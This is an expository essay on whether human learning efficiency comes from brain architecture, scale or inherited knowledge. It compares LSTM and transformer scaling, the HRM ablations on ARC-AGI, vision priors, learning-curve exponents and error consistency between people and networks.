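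Researchers still disagree about how closely this workspace resembles a human one. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another company. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, he was convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate steps, but he took no position on whether it amounts to a global workspace. In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues who study AI consciousness judged the case for a workspace important but not conclusive. Gurnee and colleagues themselves found no clear evidence of the separate specialised systems that a workspace is supposed to connect.

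Dehaene and Naccache are more enthusiastic, though the results also favour their own theory. They wanted to see ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing way information enters people's awareness. The Anthropic team then fed the model a blend of two country names. The model's activity reflected the proportions of the blend in early layers, but settled on one country from a little over a third of the way through the layers. Dehaene and Naccache find this encouraging but think ignition has yet to be fully demonstrated. They also note that the model seems to hold about six separate ideas at once, compared with three or four for a person.

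They see larger differences elsewhere. Activity in the brain's workspace can circulate and keep a thought going, whereas information passes through a transformer's layers only once for each token. The many layers can partly make up for this, and a model can continue a line of thought by writing it down and reading it back. A model also lacks a body that feels pleasure and pain, which is close to what Marblestone and Byrnes think is missing.

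The last difference they name is that current models have no lasting memory of past conversations. Pretraining might produce a workspace or a world model without anyone planning it, but someone has to change how a model learns for it to keep learning while in use.

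## How much does architecture matter in machine learning?

Engineers can test how much architecture matters by training neural networks with different architectures on the same data, with the same amount of computation, and comparing the results. In an ablation, they remove or replace a single component to see how much it contributes. Nobody can run this experiment on people, which would mean raising a child again with a different brain and the same experiences. The experiments on neural networks show how much a learner's organisation can matter, though not how the brain is organised.

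### From recurrent networks to transformers

Before transformers, most neural language models were recurrent networks, usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM has to compress all the earlier text into a summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer can access each earlier token.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as transformers of the same size. But LSTMs stopped benefiting from extra context after about a hundred tokens, while transformers kept improving. They also found that deep, narrow transformers predicted text about as well as shallow, wide ones with the same number of parameters.

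Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how the LSTM's disadvantage changes with scale. They trained networks of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters on the same web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They then fitted the loss to

$$L(C) = 1.9 + \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and 1.9 is the floor.

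| Design | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Transformer with older components | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the modern transformer. To reach 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. The gap grows because the exponents differ. If C_T is the computation a transformer needs for some loss and C_L is what an LSTM needs for the same loss, the formula gives

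$$\frac{C_L}{C_T} \propto C_T^{\,(0.093/0.067)-1} \approx C_T^{\,0.39}$$

so each tenfold increase in the transformer's computation makes the gap about 2.4 times wider.

The two transformers had almost the same exponent, so the improvements engineers made to the transformer after 2017 saved roughly the same proportion of computation at every size tested. Most of these improvements saved less than half. The savings also overlapped. For a small model, all the changes together, including replacing the LSTM, reduced computation by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7.

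Anson Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 3,360 at the scale of 2023 models. Switching from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and using the Chinchilla law to divide compute between model size and training data contributed a further factor of 3.7.

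These factors are much less certain than the measured gaps of 7.9 and 29, because they extend the curves to runs tens of thousands of times larger than the experiments. If the difference between the exponents were up to 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still matched the measured loss at the small end. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow the gap.

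### Why a growing advantage matters more

If a new design always needs an eighth of the computation that an older one does, the older design can match it by using eight times as much. The architectural explanation of human generality requires an advantage that greater scale can't replace. A difference in scaling exponents is closer to that, because the older design needs an ever larger multiple of the newer one's computation as both grow.

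Even so, the LSTM's curve approaches the same minimum loss as the transformer's, so with enough computation it should reach any loss the transformer can. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, and the fitted curves imply that an LSTM would have needed something like ten thousand times as many to match it. That estimate is very uncertain, but if it is even roughly right, Gwern is correct to suspect that recurrent networks would have worked at greater cost, though nobody could have paid to train this one.

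The result also bears on Patel's suggestion that people are on a different scaling curve. Kim and colleagues' training methods left the exponent for data almost unchanged, whereas the move to transformers changed the exponent for computation. A change of architecture can therefore alter how fast a learner improves as computation grows. But people are remarkable for how little data they need, and a large reduction in computation can correspond to a small reduction in data. If the number of tokens per parameter stays fixed, 29 times the computation is enough to train a network about 5.4 times larger on 5.4 times as much text. That difference in text is tiny compared with the gap in data between people and frontier models, which is a factor of tens of thousands.

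A benefit that grows with scale is also easy to miss in a small experiment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only when there is enough computation to exploit it. Progress could not then be divided into fixed shares due to better design and more computation, because each would be useless without the other. If human brains are like this, an ape-sized brain with the human design might be unimpressive, and so might a human-sized brain with an ape's design.

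### Rankings that change with size

Which architecture performs best may depend on the size of the network. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures, each trained at several sizes on the same English web text for the same number of steps. The table shows the loss for four of them (lower is better).

| Architecture | 16–19 million parameters | 2.2–2.9 billion parameters |
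|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 2.47 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer, designed by automated search | 2.45 | 1.55 |
| Lightweight convolutions, which combine nearby words | 2.50 | 1.75 |
| Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it processes it | 2.58 | 1.61 |

At the small size, the Evolved Transformer was slightly ahead and the convolutions were almost level. At the large size, the standard transformer was the best of the three, and the convolutions were far behind. Testing only the small networks would have suggested that the designs were nearly interchangeable.

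Some variants beat the standard transformer at a given size, but none improved faster as computation increased. Small changes to the transformer usually left its rate of improvement about the same, while changes to how it uses earlier tokens often slowed improvement. The Performer, for example, approximates that step in a way that takes less computation. When it grew from about 220 million to 740 million parameters, its loss fell by only 2.7%, compared with 8.4% for the standard transformer.

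Tay and colleagues also trained the networks further on language-understanding tasks. The largest Funnel Transformer and a standard transformer a quarter of its size both had a loss of 1.61, but on SuperGLUE, a set of these tasks, the Funnel Transformer scored 68.0 and the standard one scored 78.3. So two architectures can predict text equally well but differ in how well they learn something else afterwards, and comparing them by loss alone could miss an important difference in design.

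The experiment may have favoured the standard transformer, because the training settings were close to those of an earlier project built around transformers. An unfamiliar architecture may need different settings, and finding them can take years. The transformer's long lead therefore partly reflects how much work people have put into it.

### Better recipes or better data?

In September 2026, Patel and J. Han compared improvements in models with improvements in data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. The earliest recipe was OpenAI's GPT-2, and the earliest text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest recipe was OLMo-2, and the latest text came from a far larger sweep of the web, filtered by a classifier trained to pick out the most useful pages.

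They trained all 49 combinations with about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations each. In separate runs, they varied the computation up to 10¹⁹ operations to work out how much each improvement saved.

The models were hard to compare because loss depends on the text. A model trained mostly on news will predict news better than one trained mostly on patents, even if it is worse at everything else. Patel and Han therefore scored every model on the same ten tests, which were fairly easy and mostly multiple-choice. They calculated how much less computation a newer recipe or dataset needed to reach the same score as an older one.

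At 10¹⁹ operations, the improvements in data from 2019 to 2025 had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much computation, and the improvements in recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent. Adding a fixed benefit for each recipe to a fixed benefit for each dataset accounted for 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations.

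The factor of 3.7 comes from comparing recipes for transformers only, so it leaves out the change from LSTMs to transformers. The recipes also include more than architecture, such as learning rates and how the training program updates the parameters. The factor therefore doesn't measure how much architecture matters in general. The modest gain fits Gundlach's finding that later changes to the transformer saved little compute.

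Patel and Han warn that small runs like theirs miss benefits that appear only at scale. Their largest runs used about 60,000 times less computation than Chinchilla. Many changes to model recipes keep large training runs from breaking down, a problem small runs don't have. Selecting text carefully may also matter less for a large model, which has room to learn from mediocre pages as well as good ones. So recipes could matter more than data at the scale of commercial models.

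The choice of tests also matters. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020s dataset that includes legal opinions, patents and scientific papers, did worse than those trained on the Reddit-based one. That may be because little of this material helps with easy questions in ordinary English. The ranking might have been different on tests of law or programming.

The experiment shows that learners with the same architecture can differ in efficiency because one has better material. Parents and teachers choose much of what a child hears and practises, so some of the human advantage could come from better material. But a twelvefold reduction in computation explains only a small part of the gap between how much text people and frontier models learn from.

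### A network modelled on the brain

In June 2025, Wang, Li and colleagues reported in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that a network with 27 million parameters and no pretraining on text had scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1. They compared this with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 21.2% for Claude 3.7. The result seemed to show that a brain-like architecture could make a very small network perform well.

Their model, HRM, has two parts, inspired by how different areas of the brain work at different speeds. A fast module does detailed calculations for several steps while a slow one, meant for planning, stays fixed. The slow module then updates using the result, and the fast one starts again. The whole process repeats in an outer loop, which refines the answer until the network signals that it is finished or reaches a limit.

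Wang's team also found a resemblance to the mouse brain. They measured how many independent directions a module's activity varied in, using

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where λ_i is the amount of variation in direction i. Activity that varies equally in ten directions has a PR of 10, and activity that varies in only one has a PR of 1. After training on Sudoku, the slow module had a PR of about 90 and the fast one about 30, a ratio of 3. The corresponding ratio between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex is about 2.25. An untrained copy of HRM showed no such difference. Wang and colleagues suggested that this might explain the model's success, though they acknowledged that the evidence was only a correlation.

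Two months later, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested that explanation. HRM scored 32% on hidden tasks, still impressive for its size but slightly below o3-mini's 34.5%. ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the system. Without tuning, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM on the public tasks. HRM also used more computation, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

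The outer loop mattered far more. Refining the answer once raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes gave twice the score of one. Most of the benefit came during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass to answer.

Training on the right tasks also mattered. HRM trained on the worked examples from the ARC tasks it was later tested on, though not on the test answers. When ARC Prize removed all other tasks from training, its score fell only from 41% to 31%. HRM also can't attempt a task it hasn't trained on, because at test time it receives a code identifying the task instead of the examples. So it learned hundreds of particular rules more than how to work out new ones.

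Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, reached a similar conclusion. They removed the slow module and gave the fast one twice as many layers. The simpler network did as well or slightly better, and its run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. The two-speed design therefore wasn't necessary for the performance it was supposed to explain, whatever the resemblance to the mouse cortex means.

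Wang's team had reported that their design more than doubled a transformer's score, but they had introduced the hierarchy together with the mechanism for repeating and stopping, so their comparison can't show which one helped. ARC Prize kept that mechanism and changed only the network it repeats, which makes its result much better evidence about the hierarchy.

Design still matters, because the outer loop is a design choice. The loop is also brain-like in a broad sense, because activity in the brain circulates too. A later system, the Tiny Recursive Model, kept the repeated refinement but used one network with about 7 million parameters. According to ARC Prize, it scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, better than HRM.

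The loop also doesn't necessarily reason as a person would. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that HRM tends to settle on the first stable answer it reaches, which may be wrong. But *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), which appeared more than a year after the ablation, still gives the original explanation, attributing HRM's success to its "hierarchical nature".

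### Assumptions about images

In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) beat both systems without any loop in the network's reasoning. They treated each puzzle as a picture and trained a standard vision transformer with 18 million parameters to turn the first grid into the second. They then added, one at a time, assumptions that hold for most pictures.

| Change | ARC-AGI-1 score |
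|---|---|
| Treat the grid as a single line of cells | 26.8% |
| Give each cell a position in two dimensions | 43.0% |
| Process cells in small square patches | 45.4% |
| Train on copies moved around the picture | 48.3% |
| Train on copies at different sizes | 54.5% |

These priors doubled the score with little or no change in the network's size. This supports the inherited-knowledge explanation, at least for visual puzzles, since people approach the grids already knowing that a shape stays the same when it moves or gets bigger. Knowledge and architecture are hard to tell apart here too. The first two changes altered how the network takes in the picture, while the last two altered its training data. An engineer can build an assumption into the architecture or teach it through examples, so a machine might be able to learn a prior that people are born with.

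Such a prior seems to stay useful for longer on some tasks than on others. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) compared artificial networks with the visual areas of monkeys' brains. Networks with strong built-in assumptions about images resembled those areas more closely when data was limited, but training on more images reduced the differences between architectures. By contrast, *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers* (Li, 2024) found that an ordinary vision transformer failed on most ARC tasks even after training on a million examples of each. One reason may be that a single wrong cell makes the whole ARC answer wrong.

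Hu's team chose assumptions that suited these puzzles, and there is no reason to expect them to help with grammar or algebra. The network scored only 8.3% even on ARC-AGI-2. Vision accounted for only part of the result on ARC-AGI-1. The network also trained briefly on the examples in each new task and took a vote among its answers to 510 moved and resized versions of the puzzle. With one version and one guess, it got 35.9% right. Voting raised this to 49.8%, and the second guess that ARC allows raised it to 54.5%.

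"Hierarchical reasoning" and "vision" each name one part of a system that also depends on its training data, repeated attempts and method of choosing an answer. Designers usually name a system after the part they found most interesting, which may not be the part that made it work. A claim that people are intelligent because of a particular brain structure could be wrong in the same way, even if the structure is real, current AI lacks it and the explanation sounds convincing. HRM's two modules were also real, absent from other models and convincingly explained before anyone tried replacing them.

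## What evidence would separate design from quantity?

ARC Prize could test the explanation for HRM's success by replacing the model's two modules. But researchers mostly have to use people's behaviour to infer how people learn, which is hard because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) mentions two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which turn any list into the same sorted list. We can't tell which program is running from its output, but we can from the number of comparisons it makes. If the numbers are already in order, a simple version of Quicksort makes 45 comparisons to sort ten of them, while Mergesort makes at most 25. For a thousand numbers, Quicksort makes 499,500 and Mergesort fewer than 9,000. The difference is much easier to see on the longer list. In the same way, we may learn more about two learners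 from how their need for data grows than from comparing them once.

### Different mechanisms, same behaviour

Philosophers call the general problem multiple realisability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* credits the idea to Hilary Putnam, who pointed out in 1967 that octopuses seem to feel pain although their nervous systems are very unlike ours. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, defines it as one mental process having more than one "relevantly different" physical basis. A brain and a computer chip always differ physically, but a difference is relevant to the architectural explanation only if it changes how well the system learns.

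In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagined Martians whose behaviour we couldn't distinguish from our own, until psychologists discover that they think by different steps. One species might reason directly in ordinary language, for instance, while the other first translates sentences into a logical notation with simpler rules. Block thought it would be chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent for that reason. On his view, a person and an AI model could both be intelligent and still have different designs.

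But Block also held that the inner process matters. He described a machine that converses sensibly by looking up each reply in an enormous list, and argued that it has no intelligence at all. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's use of language, rather than its inner process, shows that it isn't intelligent. Either way, a list has to fit in memory. There are about 10 to the power 20 pairs of ten-digit numbers, too many to list in a terabyte, so a computer with that much storage that can multiply any pair must be calculating. Behaviour is therefore better evidence of a mechanism when we also know how much the learner can store and what it has already seen.

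A large network can also learn a structure that nobody built into it. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports that many kinds of trained network represent information roughly as in a scheme Smolensky designed by hand in 1990, with separate codes for things and for the roles they fill. So a test that detects symbols in people's behaviour can't show whether people are born with them or learn them.

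Priors are similarly hard to interpret. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) ask what a learner will conclude from the single example "1,2 → 3". A learner that thinks of the number line may guess that "3,4 → 5" is also valid, while one that looks for matching characters may prefer "3,4 → 3". Either preference could come from the learner's wiring or from earlier training. Griffiths and colleagues describe networks that acquired human-like preferences by practising on many related tasks, as Lake and Baroni's network did. They conclude that combining ideas, producing novelty and learning quickly no longer count as evidence that human minds use symbols in a way neural networks don't.

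Earlier practice can change the order in which a network learns. In *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019), ordinary networks learned stronger patterns in the data before weaker ones, while networks that had practised on many similar problems learned nearly all the patterns at once. Only the practised networks were LSTMs, so practice may not explain the whole difference. But a researcher who saw only how the two kinds of network learned might easily have mistaken an effect of experience for a difference in design.

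### How the gap changes with more data

Suppose that two learners will eventually reach the same minimum error, and that each one's error above that minimum falls as

$$\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where D is the number of examples. The first learner has B = 1 and β = 0.28, the exponent that Hoffmann and colleagues originally published for language data. A better learner could differ from it in at least three ways:

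- It could have the same exponent but a B that is 6.9 times smaller.
- It could have the same B but an exponent of 0.56.
- It could have the same B and exponent but start with knowledge worth 999,000 examples.

The table shows how many examples each of these better learners needs to match the first one.

| First learner | Smaller B | Doubled exponent | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
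| 1 billion | 1 million | 32,000 | 999 million |
| 1 trillion | 1 billion | 1 million | Almost 1 trillion |

At a million examples, all three look a thousand times more efficient than the first learner. A single ratio, such as a teenager's practice compared with a fleet's or a child's words compared with a frontier model's, therefore can't distinguish them without further measurements.

With a smaller B, the saving stays at a thousandfold however much data there is. With a doubled exponent it keeps growing, because setting the two errors equal gives

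$$\frac{1}{D_1^{0.28}}=\frac{1}{D_2^{0.56}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad D_2=\sqrt{D_1}$$

The saving is a thousandfold at a million examples and a millionfold at a trillion. These figures depend on what we count as one example, since counting sentences instead of words would change B, but the saving grows with the number of examples either way. The head start of 999,000 examples, by contrast, becomes almost worthless to a learner that needs a trillion.

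A constant saving in training examples could come from many ordinary improvements, such as a better memory or cleaner data. When the saving grows, as it did between LSTMs and transformers, the better learner gets relatively more out of each further example, perhaps because it makes better use of what it already knows. A widening gap between people and models would therefore favour the view that people learn in a different way.

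### Other causes of a widening gap

Size alone can produce a widening lead. Suppose that two networks learn in exactly the same way, but the smaller can never get within 0.01 of the minimum error because it can't store enough. To match the error that the larger network reaches with a million examples, the smaller needs about 10 million. To match what the larger reaches with 10 million, it needs about 59 billion. Once the larger has had more than about 14 million, the smaller can never match it. A researcher who plotted this growing ratio might wrongly conclude that the larger network had a better learning rule. To test for this effect, researchers can compare people with networks of several sizes and see whether people's lead stops widening as the networks grow.

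Inherited knowledge can also change the exponent if it tells the learner what to ignore. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, gives a standard result for a learner that has to estimate a quantity from d features and knows only that the quantity changes smoothly. The best exponent it can be sure of is

$$\frac{2s}{2s+d}$$

where s measures the smoothness. If s is 2 and there are eight features, the exponent is 1/3. A learner that already knows which two of the eight matter can achieve 2/3. This kind of prior saves more as data accumulates, unlike the head start in the table.

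Novikov's main argument is that the shape of a learning curve chiefly reflects the environment. In his simplest model, the learner masters each situation the first time it occurs, so the error is the chance that the next situation is a new one:

$$x(D)=\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^D$$

where p_k is how often situation k occurs. If all situations are equally common, the error falls exponentially. If the k-th most common occurs in proportion to 1/k², the error falls as a power law with an exponent of 1/2. If the proportion is 1/k^1.5, so that rare situations are more frequent overall, the exponent drops to 1/3. The same learner then needs 1,000 times as much data to cut its error tenfold, instead of 100 times. Two learners with different exponents may therefore only have grown up in different worlds.

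In the same model, a learner that remembers a new situation only one time in ten needs ten times as much data at every stage, so its B is larger but its exponent is unchanged. Novikov acknowledges that his model leaves out generalisation and the transfer of skills, which is where people may have an advantage. If people and networks received the same examples and still had different exponents, generalisation and transfer would be good places to look for the cause.

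Someone may also have chosen the examples well. If a learner is looking for a dividing line between 0 and 1, and each example shows whether one point lies above or below the line, it takes about a million random examples to locate the line to within a millionth. It takes only 20 if each point is in the middle of the remaining gap, because each example then halves the gap.

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) showed that choosing from a fixed pool of examples can have a similar effect. In the paper's theory, a simple network learns to copy another network's decisions, and a program keeps only the examples closest to the dividing line. The error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept if the program keeps a smaller fraction as the pool grows. With a constant fraction, the error eventually goes back to falling as a power law with the original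 exponent. When examples are scarce, it is better to keep the easy ones, which lie far from the line. In the paper's experiments, image networks trained on selected pictures also improved faster than a power law.

This is hard to do in practice. Sorscher and colleagues tried ten ways of choosing pictures from ImageNet, a large standard collection, and found that most worked poorly. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score examples and keep the best are generally unsuitable when they keep 30% or less of the data, so they can't beat the power law. The theory also counts only the examples the network finally trains on, not the whole pool a program had to search to find them.

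But it does show that an exponent can change without any change in the network. In people, an advantage from well-chosen exercises would support the architectural explanation if a child's own curiosity leads her to them, because the advantage is then part of how she learns. If a teacher picks them, the advantage lies in the teaching.

### Six tests

No single test avoids all these problems, but several different tests are unlikely to fail in the same way. The table lists the result we would expect under each explanation.

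| Test | Architectural | Quantitative | Inherited knowledge | What could mislead | Has anyone done it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give people and networks the same examples and plot their learning | People's lead lasts, and may widen, however large the network | The lead shrinks as networks grow | The lead is smallest on unfamiliar material | Unequal earlier experience; settings chosen to match people | Yes, on a simple sorting task |
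| Raise one general learner on varied experience, then teach it a new skill briefly | It needs far more teaching than a person | A large enough one learns as fast as a person | It learns as fast if it starts with the right assumptions | Earlier practice on similar tasks | In part, with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, but not Byrnes's driving version |
| Remove familiar cues for both sides | People keep most of their lead | Larger networks close whatever gap remains | People lose most of their lead | Some cues always remain | Yes, in simple video games |
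| Add or remove one component at several sizes | Its benefit lasts or grows with size | Size makes up for its absence | Suitable training makes up for its absence | Poor settings; interactions with other parts | Yes, in networks |
| Compare which items people and models get wrong | Their errors differ even at equal scores | Errors converge as models grow | Errors converge after similar experience | Too few items; inconsistent answers | Yes, mostly with images |
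| Damage selected parts of brains and networks | The losses form different patterns | Large networks show the human pattern | The pattern depends on starting assumptions | Similar damage can have different causes | Yes, in patients and in models separately |

The test with familiar cues works only if neither humans nor AI can use those cues. Dubey and colleagues removed such cues by redrawing games, and Tsividis and colleagues did so by using plain blocks.

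If a brain-like component gave a network an advantage that lasted as the network grew, the component would be a good candidate to explain the human advantage, though people might get the same advantage in another way.

### The same lessons for people and networks

*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest match between human and machine lessons. The researchers asked 207 people to sort pictures of bugs into good and bad. The eight bugs differed in their bodies, antennae and wings. One of these features gave the right answer for six of the bugs, and the other two bugs were exceptions. Each person completed 240 trials, seeing one bug at a time and finding out after each answer whether it was right. The researchers then trained a small network for each person on the same bugs in the same order.

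Some people were introduced to the exceptions gradually, some saw the same mix throughout, and some saw fewer and fewer exceptions. Overall, everyone saw each bug equally often. The table shows how many of the people and networks followed the rule and its exceptions in a final test.

| Order of the lessons | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| More exceptions over time | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| The same mix throughout | 44.4% | 41.3% |
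| Fewer exceptions over time | 19.4% | 29.2% |

When the mix of examples stayed the same throughout, both people and networks tended to learn the simple rule first, so they initially did worse than chance on the exceptions. Each network had only 32 internal units, so a bias toward simple rules and a sensitivity to the order of lessons evidently don't require a special human design.

The experiment provides much less evidence about speed. Rubruck and colleagues chose the network's learning rate and internal noise to match people's average scores, and assumed that it lapsed on 30% of trials. A network tuned to learn as fast as possible might have beaten people. The network received each bug as three numbers, whereas people had to notice the features in a picture. Because the same eight bugs were repeated, the experiment can't be used to estimate an exponent for new data.

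A second experiment, with 1,027 other people, is more convincing because the researchers kept the network's settings and refitted only the lapse rates. The learners first practised on different bugs, using either one feature or a combination of two. If people get stuck on simple rules in the same way as networks, introducing exceptions gradually should help more after one-feature practice. By the last part of training it had, raising the share of people using the rule and its exceptions from 41.7% to 78.8% after one-feature practice and from 51.4% to 73.4% after two-feature practice. The networks' accuracy on exceptions rose by 5.1 percentage points after one-feature practice and 1.8 points after two-feature practice.

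In the networks, the team could also test the cause by freezing the internal layer so that only the final step could learn. The type of practice then no longer affected the benefit, so the effect depended on how practice had changed the way the networks represented the bugs internally. The evidence for people is indirect, because Rubruck and colleagues had to estimate from reaction times which features people were attending to.

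Practice before a test can also make a comparison fairer. Prinster (2019), in *On sample efficiency in artificial and biological agents*, put both kinds of agent through initial learning before comparing them on the same tasks, to control for what they already knew. Such practice can teach everyone the format and the controls, but it can't remove what people learned in childhood. A new version of the bug experiment would therefore need material that neither a childhood nor a large body of text helps with. It would also need networks of very different sizes.

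### Who makes which mistakes

Two students can both score 75% and fail completely different questions. That would suggest that they think differently. If they fail the same questions, they may be using the same method. Geirhos and colleagues call this error consistency and measure it as

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}} \qquad\text{where}\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

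- p_1 and p_2 are the two students' scores.
- c_obs is the share of questions that both got right or both got wrong.
- c_exp is the share we would expect if their mistakes were unrelated.

For two students who score 75%, c_exp is 0.625. If they are both right or both wrong on 80% of the questions, κ is 0.47. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and 1 means they fail exactly the same questions.

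Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with 16 image-recognition networks on unusual pictures, such as line drawings and objects with the wrong texture. People's errors agreed with one another well beyond chance, and the networks' errors agreed even more. But the agreement between people's errors and networks' errors was close to what chance would produce for both kinds of picture (κ near zero). A network modelled on the visual areas of the primate brain made much the same errors as an ordinary one.

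This is good evidence that those networks recognised objects differently from people, but weaker evidence about why. The networks had different architectures but made similar mistakes, and all had trained on the same collection of photographs. Training may therefore have mattered more than architecture, and people's different errors could also come from their different experience. *LAION-C* (2025), using other pictures, reports a κ of between 0.15 and 0.45 for more recent models, so their errors still differ a good deal from people's.

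Better performance doesn't necessarily make a model's answers more human. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) found that how often models named silhouettes correctly was separate from how often they gave the usual human answer. This is evidence against a simple version of the quantitative explanation, in which models become more like people in every way as they improve, but not against the claim that larger models can learn as efficiently as people do.

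A low κ can also mislead. In Geirhos and colleagues' silhouette test, people averaged 75% and networks 54%. Even if a network that scored 54% failed every picture a typical person failed, the difference in scores would limit κ to 0.56. With only 160 pictures, two unrelated sets of errors could also easily give a κ of 0.1 by chance. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) is about this uncertainty from chance.

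People and models may also be inconsistent. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) found that different groups of people agreed only weakly about which pairs of shapes were hard to compare, so even a perfect model of one group would match another only weakly. The paper's model failed to reproduce people's errors. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared language models with individual people on invented words, and GPT-4o gave the same answer three times in a row for only about a third of the items. The models showed little of people's sensitivity to the parts of words, but answers that vary this much from one run to the next can't closely match any person's.

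Even a κ of 1 would not prove that people and a model use the same method. Quicksort and mergesort, for example, use different methods to sort a list but produce the same result. Griffiths and colleagues recommend comparing reaction times, confidence and people's own explanations as well as errors. If a model matched people on all of these in tasks unlike its training data, the match would be much harder to explain as a coincidence.

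### Evidence from inside the learner

Brain recordings need interpretation too. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) tested how well the usual comparisons between models and brains could identify a known architecture. The researchers put an artificial network in place of the brain and scored other networks by how well they predicted its activity. Even under unrealistically good conditions, the reliability of the results varied a great deal with the architecture and the pictures used. An older network, AlexNet, predicted real brain activity at least as well as it predicted its own activity. A high score therefore can't establish that a brain and a model have the same architecture.

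*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) ran a similar check on a simulated zebrafish whose circuits were known. An automated search found models that predicted its neural activity very accurately on ordinary test data but failed on new kinds of stimuli, because they relied on statistical shortcuts instead of the real mechanism. When the search also had information about the wiring, it could recover the mechanism. This suggests that studies of human brains should combine anatomical data with tests on material unlike anything used to fit the model.

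Selective damage gives more direct evidence, because it can show whether an ability depends on a particular part. Varley's patients could still do arithmetic after losing most of their grammar, and AlKhamissi's team impaired language models' command of language by switching off a small group of units. In a closer comparison, patients and damaged models would do the same tasks, and researchers would predict beforehand which abilities should survive. If different abilities survived in patients than in models, even very large ones, that would support a difference in organisation.

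Even if the patterns matched, their origin would still be in question, because the language units in AlKhamissi's models formed during training. Children who lose the usual language areas around birth often develop language in the other half of the brain, so those areas don't seem to be indispensable at the start of life. Researchers could run the corresponding experiment on a network by disabling its language units early in training, then measuring whether other units take over and how much extra text they need.
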